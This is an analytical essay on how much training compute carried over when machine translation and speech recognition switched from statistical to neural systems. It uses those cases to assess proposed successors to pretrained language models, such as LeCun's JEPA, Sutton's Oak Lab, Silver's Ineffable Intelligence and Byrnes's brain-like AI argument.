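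The second model learns from parallel text, the same material in two languages. *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation* (Koehn, Och and Marcu, 2003) used the proceedings of the European Parliament, with over 20 million words in each of eleven languages. Nobody had marked which word translated which, so the first step was word alignment. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, a Google patent application (Brants, Dean and colleagues, 2008), explains that a program needs translation probabilities, such as how often "hello" becomes "bonjour", to link the words in each pair of sentences, but needs those links to calculate the probabilities. It therefore starts by guessing the probabilities, uses them to estimate the links, uses the links to improve the probabilities, and repeats.

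The program then builds a phrase table. It collects every pair of short word sequences whose words link only to each other, and counts how often each pair occurs. In a small example from *Phrase Based Translation* (Choi, 2015), "cat" and "chat" have a probability of 0.9 and "house" and "maison" have 0.6. A phrase doesn't have to be a grammatical unit. The German "es gibt" literally means "it gives", but the table can record that it translates as "there is". Koehn and colleagues extracted about 2 million phrase pairs of up to three words from 320,000 sentence pairs, and found that longer phrases hardly helped.

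The n-gram language model supplies P(e). It is a table of how often each sequence of up to n words appears in a large collection of English. The probability that "wheelbarrow" follows "red" is the number of times "red wheelbarrow" appears divided by the number of times "red" appears. If a sequence never appears, the model uses a shorter one and applies a penalty.

Finally, the decoder searches for the best translation. It builds the English sentence from left to right, each time choosing some untranslated foreign words and adding a translation from the phrase table. It can't try every combination, so it keeps only the most promising partial translations. Koehn and colleagues found that keeping the best 100 at each stage was enough.

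Suppose the system has translated the start of a French sentence as "she went" and only "maison" is left to translate. The phrase table gives "house" a probability of 0.6 and "home" 0.4, but the language model gives "house" a probability of 0.0001 after "went" and "home" 0.02. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.00006 for "house" and 0.008 for "home", so the decoder chooses "home".

Scale mattered most for the language model, because ordinary text is much easier to find than parallel text. Brants and colleagues describe training collections of tens to hundreds of billions of words, and one of about a trillion tokens from public web pages. GPT-3's pretraining compute corresponds to only about 300 billion tokens by the 6ND rule. But the "large language models" in the patent's title are tables of counts. Counting every sequence of one to five words in a trillion tokens takes about 5 ×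 10¹² additions, and the hard part is storing and sorting the results. By 2013, one machine with 140 gigabytes of memory could build such a model from 126 billion tokens in 2.8 days.

### Neural scores in the old system

Neural networks entered translation as an extra part of the phrase-based system. In *Fast and Robust Neural Network Joint Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, Devlin, Zbib and colleagues (2014) trained a network to predict each word of a translation from the words before it and a window of words in the original. Any existing decoder could use the network's output as one more score. On an Arabic-to-English test, adding the network improved on a strong baseline by 3.0 points on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

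A neural network could also replace the whole translation system. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) used one recurrent network to read a sentence and a second to write the translation. A recurrent network processes one word at a time and keeps a running memory. Both networks started from random parameters and used no alignments, phrase table or n-gram model.

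The results on a public English-to-French test were close enough that the old system was still worth keeping:

| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| One neural model | 30.6 |
| Phrase-based baseline | 33.3 |
| Five neural models together | 34.8 |
| Baseline's 1,000 best translations, rescored by five neural models | 36.5 |
| Best earlier system on the test | 37.0 |

For the fourth row, the phrase-based system listed its 1,000 best translations of each sentence, and the researchers chose among them by averaging its scores with those of the neural models. Choosing the best translation every time would have scored about 45. The neural models could already beat the baseline on their own, but they were more useful for choosing among the phrase-based system's translations.

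This design squeezes the whole sentence into one fixed-size memory before translation starts. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) addressed this weakness in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. Their network keeps a record for every word of the original. Before it writes each new word, it calculates how relevant each record is and takes a weighted average, a mechanism called attention that transformers later relied on. In effect, the network learns its own word alignment without being trained on alignments from the old software. For example, it correctly linked "European Economic Area" to "zone économique européenne", where the words come in the opposite order.

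Bahdanau and colleagues' network scored 28.5 on the full test, well below the 33.3 of Moses, the standard open-source phrase-based system. But the network's vocabulary had only 30,000 words in each language. On sentences without unknown words, the network scored 36.2 and Moses scored 35.6, even though Moses was trained on an additional 418 million words of French text.

### Google's replacement

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes the network that Google built to replace its phrase-based system. The network had eight recurrent layers to encode the source sentence and eight to produce the translation, joined by attention, and all of its parameters started as small random numbers. Training a basic English-to-French model took about six days on 96 Nvidia K80 graphics chips.

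Google reported that the new system made about 60% fewer translation errors than the old one. This figure is less direct than it sounds. People who knew both languages rated translations of 500 sentences for each language pair from 0 to 6, and the 60% is the share of the gap between the old system and human translators that the network closed:

(network's score − old system's score) ÷ (human score − old system's score)

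For English to Chinese, the old system scored 4.035, the network 4.594 and human translators 4.987, so the network closed about 59% of the gap between the old system and human translators. For English to Spanish, it closed 87%. Raters saw fairly simple sentences from Wikipedia and news sites, without their context. The improvement was large, but the results don't show that the network could translate a long document nearly as well as a person.

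On public English-to-German data, the neural network learned from 5 million sentence pairs and scored 24.6. The phrase-based system scored 20.7, although it also had an n-gram model built from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. So the old method's need for enormous amounts of text in the target language did not carry over to the neural network.

After training the English-to-French network, Google also tried three more days of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the network for translations that overlapped more with human ones. The BLEU score rose by about one point, but raters did not like the translations any better, so Wu and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of their tests on Google's own data.

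### What translation kept

The new networks took over none of the old systems' learned numbers. They couldn't easily have done so, because a table of phrase counts has no obvious place among a network's parameters. Most of what surrounded those numbers survived:

| Part of the old system | In the neural systems of 2014 to 2016 |
|---|---|
| Word alignments | Discarded; attention learned the job from scratch |
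| Phrase table | Discarded |
| n-gram language model | Discarded, and its text mostly unused |
| Decoder | A simpler version of the same search |
| Parallel text | Kept |
| Public test sets and BLEU | Kept |
| Tools for splitting and selecting text | Partly kept |

Even the smaller tools stayed in use. Bahdanau and colleagues split their text into words with a script from Moses, and Google calculated BLEU with another. Google's network split rare words into pieces with a method that the company's speech team had developed for Japanese and Korean. Google's private translation data for each language pair was also 100 to 1,000 times larger than the public sets, and the network could learn from all of it at once. A newcomer with the same idea but no parallel text would have had a much harder time.

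Hardware carried over less well, because phrase-based systems ran on ordinary processors and the neural networks needed graphics chips for training. Google could still run the trained network on ordinary processors, but its new specialised chips ran it 3.4 times faster.

The old statistical system also remained useful for some time after neural models surpassed it. *NICT's Neural and Statistical Machine Translation Systems* (2018) describes a Japanese research institute's entries in a news translation contest two years after Google's paper. The team merged 100 candidate translations from Moses with the candidates from its neural system and rescored them all, partly with Moses' two n-gram models. This could find a better translation than either system's first choice. The neural models had also trained on data made from ordinary target-language text, which the first networks did not use. A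 model translated this text into the source language to create new sentence pairs, a method called "back-translation."

### Speech recognition before the switch

Speech recognisers used nearly the same equation as phrase-based translators. They searched for the words that maximised P(words) × P(sound | words). As in translation, an n-gram language model supplied the first factor, while two statistical models together supplied the second.

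A hidden Markov model represents speech over time as a path through a series of states, each representing part of a speech sound. It gives the probability of staying in a state or moving to the next one. The states are hidden because the recogniser receives only the audio. A vowel sounds different after "c" than after "m", so a large system has separate states for the same sound depending on the sounds around it, and often has thousands of states in total.

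A Gaussian mixture model then scores how well each state fits a short slice of sound, called a frame. The system first reduces the frame to a list of measurements x. For a state s,

p(x | s) = w₁N₁(x) + w₂N₂(x) + … + w_M N_M(x),

where each N is a bell curve with its own centre and width in every measurement, and the weights w add up to 1. One bell curve might fit the way men say a sound and another the way women say it.

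Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, give the size of a strong system for Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone conversations. It had 9,304 states with 40 bell curves each and used 39 measurements per frame. Each curve needs 39 centres, 39 widths and a weight, so the mixtures had

9,304 × 40 × 79 ≈ 29.4 million parameters.

Speech researchers had used small neural networks to predict states two decades earlier, but Hinton and colleagues explain that neither the hardware nor the training methods of the time could handle networks with many layers and a lot of data. The gains were too small for the networks to replace the Gaussian mixtures, so researchers mostly used them to supply the mixtures with extra measurements. Translation had a similar false start, with attempts at end-to-end learning as early as 1991.

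### Replacing one part

The breakthrough systems that Hinton and colleagues review were hybrids. They replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a deep neural network and kept the hidden Markov model, the language model and the decoder. The network typically looks at 11 neighbouring frames and gives the probability of every state for the middle one. This is the wrong way round for the hidden Markov model, which needs the probability of the sound given the state, so the system divides by how common the state is:

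p(x | s) is proportional to P(s | x) ÷ P(s)

For example, silence might make up 30% of frames and a rare vowel state 0.1%. If the network assigns a frame a 60% probability of being silence and a 1% probability of being the vowel, dividing by those frequencies gives 2 for silence and 10 for the vowel. The frame therefore counts as better evidence for the vowel, even though silence is more probable.

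To train the network, the researchers needed the correct state for every frame. People could not have labelled hundreds of hours of speech by hand, with thousands of states to choose from, so the researchers used the old recogniser to produce the labels. Given a recording and its transcript, it worked out the most likely sequence of states, a procedure called forced alignment. The network then learned to predict those states.

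The quality of these labels affected the neural system's accuracy. In work on voice searches for Microsoft's Bing, alignments from a recogniser with a lower error rate led to a final neural system with a lower error rate in every case tested. On Switchboard, updating the alignments cut the network's word error rate (mistakes as a share of the words spoken) from 19.6% to 18.6%.

So the hybrids did inherit compute from the models they replaced, through outputs rather than parameters. This resembles a teacher model writing training data for a student, and here the student clearly did better:

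| Task | Hours of training speech | Errors with Gaussian mixtures | Errors with the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |
| Bing voice search (whole sentences) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |

The student models could outperform the teacher models because the teachers had the transcripts during alignment, and finding when a known sentence was spoken is far easier than recognizing an unknown one.

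The Switchboard network also needed much less training speech. An older system needed 2,000 hours of speech, several passes over each recording and 102 million parameters to reach an error rate of 18.6%. As in translation, the older method still helped when combined with the neural one. On Google's voice input task, combining the network with the Gaussian system cut the error rate from 12.2% to 11.8%.

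### Removing the rest

End-to-end recognisers dropped the hidden Markov model and the alignments. The oldest of the main methods, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), dates from 2006. The network outputs a letter or a blank for every frame, and a rule then merges repeated letters and removes the blanks. With three frames, there are five ways to spell "at", where – is a blank: aat, att, –at, a–t and at–. Training raises the total probability of all five, so nobody has to decide in advance which frame belongs to which letter.

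Sutskever and colleagues pointed out that CTC assumes the output comes in the same order as the input. A transcript follows the order of the speech, but a translation often changes the order of the original sentence.

In 2014, the Chinese company Baidu used CTC in Deep Speech, a recurrent network that converted sound to letters without a dictionary of pronunciations. Listen, Attend and Spell, which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Google introduced in 2015, replaced CTC with attention, a method taken from translation. One network processes the recording, and another produces the transcript letter by letter, focusing on the relevant stretch of sound for each letter.

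Both systems learned from ordinary recordings and transcripts, so the old recogniser's alignments had been useful but were not a lasting requirement. The last part of the old system, the separate language model, took longer to replace. Both new systems made fewer errors when a language model helped choose among their outputs, and the first version of Listen, Attend and Spell still made more errors than Google's best hybrid.

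Speech recognition switched to neural models in stages over several years. At each stage, researchers kept the recordings, transcripts and benchmarks. Much of the know-how also moved between speech recognition and machine translation. Translation adopted word pieces from speech recognition, which in turn adopted attention from translation.

### A kind of pretraining that became optional

The 2012 networks also had a pretraining stage. Researchers first trained each network's layers one at a time, without labels, to model the patterns in the sound. They then used labels to adjust the whole network. The pretraining stage had little in common with next-token prediction.

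Pretraining seemed essential at first. On TIMIT, a small set of recordings used for early tests, it always helped networks with several layers. On the much larger Switchboard set, it cut the error rate by less than one percentage point, and by even less in networks with five or more layers. Hinton and colleagues concluded that carefully choosing the scale of a network's initial random weights could save about as much training time with less effort. A year or so later, leading groups agreed that developers with a very large amount of labelled speech didn't need pretraining.

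The Bing experiments suggest this was because extra labelled speech helped more than extra unlabelled speech. Adding 24 hours of unlabelled speech to the pretraining raised the share of sentences the system got right only from 69.6% to 69.8%, while adding the same amount of labelled speech to the later stage raised it to 71.7%.

Speech recognition did stop needing pretraining, which shows that an early method can make a stage look more necessary than it is. But this is weak evidence about whether reinforcement learning for reasoning could work without pretraining. In speech recognition, the network gets a label for every frame that picks one of 9,304 states and carries up to 13 bits of information, while a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per attempt. Labelled speech could replace the old pretraining because it provided so much information, and nothing comparable exists for most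 of the tasks developers now teach with reinforcement learning.

### The return to pretrained models

Both fields have since gone back to reusing compute spent on earlier models, this time models trained on far more than one task's data. In speech recognition, one common starting point is Whisper, OpenAI's family of multilingual recognisers. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), which listed 86 speech recognition models in March 2026, describes several that reuse the part of Whisper that processes sound, either unchanged or with further training. Others use a network of the same design trained from scratch.

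Many recognisers now also use a pretrained language model to write the transcript. *Open ASR Leaderboard* notes that these decoders have the same architecture as ordinary transformer decoders and also produce one token at a time. Unlike ordinary decoders, they have already learned from large amounts of text and can work as language models without any audio. They therefore do the job of the earlier n-gram model inside the main network.

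Popular speech recognition models now normally use a pretrained language model as the decoder. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) draws on the 400 most-downloaded speech recognition repositories on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Its list of multilingual models includes Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR, Mistral's Voxtral, IBM's Granite Speech and Google's Gemma 4, all of which are built this way. They range from 0.8 billion to 12 billion parameters, so even the smallest is many times the size of the 2012 Switchboard network, which had 45 million. The return to inherited models is only partial, because CTC remains in use and Whisper, which has up to 1.5 billion parameters, doesn't use a pretrained language model.

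Languages with few recordings have the most to gain. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026) studies West Frisian, a minority language in the Netherlands. The researchers fine-tuned XLS-R, a network pretrained on speech in many languages, and used it to produce the five best transcripts of each recording. A large language model then chose one or wrote a corrected version. Sutskever's team rescored the phrase-based system's lists in much the same way, but here both parts are pretrained networks. The study's conventional baseline is an n-gram model of three-word sequences.

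In translation, the subtitles of the Conference on Machine Translation's annual reports reflect the move to general language models. The 2023 report is subtitled "LLMs are here but not quite there yet", the 2024 report "The LLM era is here but MT is not solved yet", and the 2025 report "Time to stop evaluating on easy test sets". Within two years, general language models had gone from showing promise to needing harder tests.

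The methods of scoring translations now also depend on pretraining. BLEU is still used after the switch to neural translation, but it only compares a translation's wording with a reference, so it can give a low score to a good translation that uses different words. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) explains that newer measures such as COMET and MetricX are language models fine-tuned on human ratings. It also finds that on some evaluation tasks, large language models agree with human annotators as well as the annotators agree with each other.

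The need for huge amounts of text in one language disappeared and later returned. The largest n-gram models of the 2000s were trained on as many as 2 trillion tokens, the first neural translators beat phrase-based systems without such text, and today's translators often start from models trained on many trillions. A forecaster in 2016 would have been right that the old requirement had disappeared but wrong to assume that it would not return. Neural translators did not need a general language model, but once developers had built very good ones for other purposes, it made little sense to train a translator from scratch.

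### How far the two cases carry

A phrase-based French-to-English system recorded which phrases corresponded and which English words tended to follow each other. It could not answer a question or write a program, and most of it was useless even for translating German. A Gaussian mixture modeled only the sounds of speech. The new networks could learn all of this again from the same parallel text and recordings, so engineers lost very little by discarding the old models.

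Switching also discarded very little compute. Sutskever's team trained each model on 12 million sentence pairs, averaging about 25 English and 29 French words each. Aligning that text means considering about 8.8 billion possible links between words. Even with 20 passes and 1,000 operations per link in each pass, alignment would take only about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. Training one of the team's neural models took roughly 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, over 10,000 times as much. Adding n-gram counts from a trillion tokens would still leave the older system's total far below that.

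Developers today have a much stronger reason to look for a way to reuse the old model. A successor to a pretrained language model would otherwise have to learn a vast range of knowledge and skills again, and pretraining the K2 flagship took about a million times as much compute as training one of Sutskever's models. Reuse may also be easier now, since developers have already moved pretrained weights between several kinds of layered network, whereas phrase tables and Gaussian mixtures had no direct equivalent in a neural translator or recogniser.

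Two successful switches are also weak evidence of how often a reset succeeds. Researchers in both fields had tried neural networks decades earlier with limited results, and anyone who predicted from those attempts that a switch was near would have been wrong.

The cases are more useful as evidence of what happens when a reset comes. Both fields kept their data, their tests and much of their know-how, which probably made the change much faster. A purely neural system first beat a phrase-based baseline on a large translation task only two years before Google's paper on the neural system that replaced its phrase-based one. At first, the old models also produced labels or candidate answers for the new ones, and there is no obvious reason why language models couldn't do the same for a very different kind of AI.

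For a compute forecast, the size of the new requirement matters most. The switch to neural models reset the requirement for translation, and the new models needed far more training compute than the old ones. The same is probably true of speech recognition, because a neural network uses nearly all of its parameters on every frame, while a Gaussian system can skip most of them. Better hardware helped make the switch possible in both fields. Neither field provides a precedent for the reset Byrnes expects, in which the new method needs a thousand times less compute than the old one.

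## Proposed successors to pretrained language models

Since late 2025, several well-known researchers have left large AI companies because they doubt that bigger language models will lead to human-level AI. They agree that today's models learn too little from experience, but they disagree about what to build instead. How much of the compute used to pretrain language models would carry over depends on the design, from none for an agent that starts from random parameters and learns only by acting, to nearly all for a better memory attached to an existing model.

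### AMI Labs and prediction in the abstract

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded AMI Labs in Paris to build "world models". He defines a world model as one that lets an agent predict the consequences of its own actions (O'Brien, 2026, *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI*). Language models and video generators instead predict raw data, such as the next word or pixel. AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) argues that predicting raw data works very well for language but poorly for cameras and other sensors, because much of what they record is unpredictable. For example, no model can predict how every leaf on a tree will move, and a robot can cross a garden without that prediction.

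LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder E turns each image into a list of numbers, and a predictor P uses the current list to predict the next one. For an image x, an action a and the image y that follows, training reduces

‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖² + λR.

The first part is the squared distance between the predicted numbers and the actual ones. The network never has to redraw the image, so the encoder can leave out details such as leaves. If the encoder gave every image the same numbers, every prediction would be perfect but useless. The penalty R prevents this, and λ sets its weight. To plan, a robot encodes a picture of its goal, predicts where various sequences of actions would lead, and chooses the one that ends closest to the goal.

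Meta's V-JEPA 2 has shown that JEPA can work on simple tasks. A robot using it moved unfamiliar objects on command. Noqta's *Yann LeCun Launches AMI Labs With $1.03 Billion Seed Round* says the system could plan after only 62 hours of training data. That figure leaves out the first stage, in which Meta trained the network on more than a million hours of internet video. JEPA therefore needs video instead of text, and the robot training builds on the video stage much as reasoning training builds on a base model.

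A smaller system called LeWorldModel comes closer to starting from nothing. It has about 15 million parameters and learns directly from pixels, and French Tech Journal reports that it plans 48 times faster than alternatives based on large pretrained models. Faster planning saves compute when someone uses the model, but it doesn't show how much training a capable version would need. French Tech Journal's *V-JEPA 2.1* adds that LeWorldModel rivalled models with pretrained encoders on simple control tasks, but that those models still performed better in visually complex 3D scenes. Even within LeCun's programme, the compute inherited from pretrained models seems to help more as tasks get harder.

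World models may also need much more training than they have had. In Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, describes current general-purpose world models as "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. First-person video of everyday tasks is harder to collect than text, so some startups pay people to cook and do laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads.

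### Oak Lab and learning without stored data

Richard Sutton, a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, wants a more thorough break from pretrained language models. In July 2026, he and Khurram Javed left another startup to found Oak Lab. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient". According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, Oak Lab's algorithms learn in real time without storing or replaying data. Ordinary pretraining and distillation both depend on a stored collection of text, so an agent that learns this way would take neither weights nor data from language models.

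The lab's plan follows Sutton's OaK design. The abstract of *The Oak Architecture* describes five steps by which an agent creates its own abstractions. Suppose a household robot starts with only camera images and motor commands. It constructs a feature, perhaps one that is active whenever the robot is holding something, and sets itself the subtask of making that feature active. It then learns an "option" by trial and error. An option is a way of behaving with a rule for when to stop, in this case picking something up. Next, the robot learns a model of where that option leads. Finally, it uses the model to plan, so it can consider picking up a cup and carrying it to the sink without working through every motor command.

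Every part of the agent keeps learning for as long as the agent runs. Each weight has its own step size, which sets how much one experience can change it, and the agent learns these step sizes too. This lets weights that have proved reliable change slowly while newer ones change quickly.

Two parts of Sutton's OaK design had no dependable method when he presented it in 2025, according to *Rich Sutton's OaK Architecture Summary* (2025), a viewer's notes on the talk. One is inventing useful features from scratch, and the other is continual learning in deep networks, which tend to overwrite old knowledge as they learn (catastrophic forgetting). In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm from his group that resets a few little-used units at a time to keep a network able to learn new things. But a network can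 stay able to learn and still forget, so the cure is unproven.

Oak Lab's long-term goal, quoted in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*, is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Current data-centre chips do about 10¹² operations per joule, or 2 × 10¹³ operations a second at 20 watts. By the 6N rule, that is enough to update all trillion parameters only about three times a second, so the agent would need much more efficient chips or would have to use a small part of its network at a time.

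Over a year, the same chip would perform about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or 1/3,300 of the number used to pretrain the K2 flagship. If a year of experience were enough, training would require very little compute by comparison. But the 20-watt figure is a target, and no experiment has shown how many years of experience such an agent would need, or how many agents would fail before one succeeded.

### Ineffable Intelligence

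David Silver led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind until January 2026, when he left to found Ineffable Intelligence (Kahn, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, 2026). Silver and Sutton had argued in a 2025 essay that AI was entering an "era of experience", in which agents would learn mainly from their own actions rather than from human data. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by two of the company's investors, sum up its method as "No pre-training. No imitation." The agent is to learn everything from motor skills to science through the consequences of its actions in a world built to teach it.

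Silver's case is mostly about data. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, he compares human data to a fossil fuel that provided a shortcut, and learning from experience to a renewable fuel. If he is right, the new method could surpass language models, but it might also need more compute, since AlphaGo Zero used a great deal just to learn Go.

A specially built world would remove one obstacle to learning without pretraining. Its designers could begin with tasks so easy that a random agent often succeeds, then make them harder as it improves. AlphaZero had a similar progression because its opponent was always as strong as it was. Language is a bigger problem. Huang and Lin think such a learner could rediscover language, but a language that agents invented among themselves would not be English. Mordatch and Abbeel saw this on a very small scale in a 2017 experiment,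 in which agents that started with no language came to use symbols with interpretable meanings in a shared simulated environment. But to work with people, Ineffable's agent would presumably have to learn a human language from humans, and it is hard to see how it could do that without human data.

Yuandong Tian, a former research director at Meta, is sceptical of this approach. He argues that reinforcement learning can go only as far as its pretrained foundation allows, according to an interview summarised in 虎嗅网's *在AI时代，我们该如何找到自己的意义？* (2026). The evidence for that limit comes from language models, so it doesn't establish what an agent trained in a different way could learn.

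Transformer reports that Ineffable raised more than $1 billion in April and is unlikely to have a product for quite some time. The forecasting company FutureSearch gives a 33% chance that Ineffable's first result will involve games or simulated environments, an 18% chance that it will be in mathematics, and a 23% chance that there will be no result by the end of 2028. A first result in games would add fairly little to what AlphaZero already showed, unless one agent learned many very different games.

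### Byrnes's argument, premise by premise

Steven Byrnes doesn't run a company or want anyone to build the successor soon, since he thinks it would be extremely dangerous. But his is the most explicit argument that it would owe little to the compute spent on language models. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Some learning algorithm can do what language models can't. Humans invented language, science and a global economy with no outside help, so the algorithm in the brain is proof that one exists.
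2. That algorithm is fairly simple. The cortex is a more or less uniform sheet that starts out random and learns, and the design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome.
3. Language models don't have it. They draw nearly all their power from imitating human text, and more scale, reinforcement learning or added software will never make up for the difference.
4. The right algorithm needs very little compute, perhaps one gaming graphics card for training as well as use.
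5. Once a version does anything impressive that language models can't, superintelligence is at most about 30 person-years of research away.

The brain proves that such an algorithm exists, and the genome is good evidence that its description is short. But an algorithm with a short description can still require a lot of compute. One commenter on the essay pointed out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model. Pretraining such a model still takes an enormous amount of compute.

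So the low compute figure has to come from estimates of what the brain computes, and these vary widely. If GPT-3's training compute is used as a low figure for a large model of 2022, Byrnes's thousandfold reduction gives about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which a card doing 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about five weeks. Another commenter put the compute of a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a thousand times more, and estimated that renting it would cost about $200,000. A third put the number of connections in the brain at 100 trillion. At one byte each, these would fill the memory of over 3,000 32-gigabyte gaming cards.

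Even 3 × 10²³ FLOP is only a seventh of the compute used to pretrain K2, so a brain-like AI that matched the brain's efficiency might well need less compute than a frontier language model. The claim that it would fit on one card is much stronger.

In the essay, Byrnes states the third premise as a belief without defending it, and says it will soon be clear whether it is true. This premise matters more for compute forecasts than any of the others, because if language models can reach the same capabilities themselves, it doesn't make much difference how little compute another method would have needed.

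### Why the break might not be so clean

In the longest reply to Byrnes, the writer accepts that a very efficient algorithm may exist but doubts that it will come first, and expects early versions to be perhaps a thousand times less efficient than the brain. If a human lifetime takes 3 × 10²³ FLOP, such a version would need 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 140 times K2's pretraining compute. Only a few companies could afford that, and they would probably use data centres built for language models. On this view, someone would automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

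Byrnes answers that the early versions would do nothing impressive, so they would not attract that kind of spending. He compares the successor to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and then very little to go far beyond it. Those who disagree estimate from Go data that going from skilled to strongly superhuman took 30 to 300 times more compute. That increase would be small for a program that fits on one card but enormous for one that already fills a data centre.

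Developers could also combine the new method with imitation. The same reply suggests that a brain-like learner would do better with 10²⁶ FLOP of training on the best human data, even though no human brain gets that. Byrnes thinks this training would hurt. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means, and a module that made her repeat his words would interfere with her learning. This is a fair objection to copying, but Alice can learn to predict what Bob will say without repeating it. The comparison between AlphaGo Zero and a network trained on human games suggests that imitation could speed up early training without being necessary in the end.

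Another possibility is that language models lack only one component, usually identified as continual learning. They can already pick up new information from the text they are given. A comment on *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, another essay by Byrnes, suggests that a model could leave notes for itself, such as where to look first the next time it encounters a certain bug. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning, because the knowledge is never stored in the model's weights.

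A model can be trained on far more text than it can read at once. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* puts the reading limit of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at about 2 million tokens, or 25 novels, while K2 was trained on over 7 million times as much text. A model can search a larger store of notes, but it can read only a little of it at a time.

Another commenter proposes that knowledge could build up across generations of models instead. A million copies of one model could each work for a week, and the developer could use the records of that work to pretrain its successor a month later. Humanity has also accumulated most of its knowledge by teaching the next generation. Byrnes expects a model trained on its own conclusions to lock in its mistakes and get steadily worse. Checking the conclusions would reduce that danger in mathematics and programming. If this approach worked, developers would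 have to repeat pretraining for every generation.

### New architectures that keep more of the old one

Some former OpenAI and Google researchers are looking for the component that current models lack rather than starting over. Jerry Tworek, who worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI, and Rohan Anil, who helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini, founded Core Automation in 2026. Axios (2026) reported in August that the company was seeking up to $500 million.

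Tworek once expected large-scale reinforcement learning to produce human-level AI by 2025. According to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese account of a conversation with the two founders, he changed his mind because rising test scores did not translate into reliability in the real world. When a deployed model fails at something new, it does not learn from the failure itself, so the laboratory has to collect examples and retrain it. He also thinks reinforcement learning is only one way to learn from experience. Someone learning to kick a ball adjusts after each attempt, but someone learning mathematics may read a definition and think about it, without a reward or a thousand repetitions.

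Tworek wants to build learning into the network, so that it can update from a few examples after release without forgetting. Anil objects that a transformer passes its input through at most a hundred or so layers before producing a token, so it can compute for longer only by writing more tokens, one after another. He regards reasoning training as a patch for this and wants an architecture that is designed for pretraining and reinforcement learning together and runs efficiently on real chips.

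The founders say this doesn't have to mean abandoning the transformer. If their design kept enough of it, Core Automation might convert existing weights. Either way, it would probably pretrain on much the same text. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* reports that the company also promised at its launch to develop learning algorithms beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning. So far these are research aims.

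Large companies are working on the same problem. Google Research's *Introducing Nested Learning* presents an architecture whose parts update at different speeds, so that fast parts can take in new information while slow ones preserve what the model knows. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, to study new architectures. These companies already have the text, chips and trained models, which gives them strong reason to prefer a successor that can use those resources.

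Unreasonable Labs, co-founded by the former DeepMind scientist Yuan Cao, keeps the whole language model and connects it to a symbolic system, a structured network of concepts that can change after training, because Cao doubts that fixed weights can produce truly new ideas. As an early demonstration, the company says its platform designed a strong, flexible and light sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. Journalists at Transformer gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem and got a similar design, so the example doesn't show that the symbolic system added anything.

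### How complete each reset would be

The table lists the proposals from the most complete reset to the least.

| Proposal | What it would take from language models | What its proponents say about compute | What experiments have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Lab | Nothing | A trillion parameters on 20 watts | Methods for parts of the design |
| Byrnes's brain-like AI | Some help with research | One gaming card | Small simulations with no practical use |
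| Ineffable Intelligence | No weights or human data | Learning can continue without limit | Superhuman board games, before the company existed |
| AMI Labs | Chips and network designs | No effort wasted on unpredictable detail | Simple robot tasks after video pretraining |
| Core Automation | Probably text, perhaps the transformer | Better use of data and chips | A research plan |
| Unreasonable Labs | A complete language model | Little | A design that an ordinary model could roughly match |

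Oak Lab's proposal would discard the most, because it abandons stored data and much of today's deep learning as well as the pretrained weights. Byrnes expects the successor to language models to learn from people and books, but not by imitating them. Ineffable's approach would reset the compute requirement for training as completely as Oak Lab's, but running its simulated worlds could easily keep today's data centres in use.

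Only the first two proposals involve so little compute that compute-based forecasts would be useless, and neither has a working system that does anything a language model can't. The evidence for the Ineffable and AMI Labs proposals is better, but it comes from methods that used a lot of compute or their own large pretraining stage.

### Language models as the researchers

Pretrained models have kept improving. The publication Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working, though it quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind giving roughly even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing. Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had posted manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that solve or make progress on 372 mathematics problems. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

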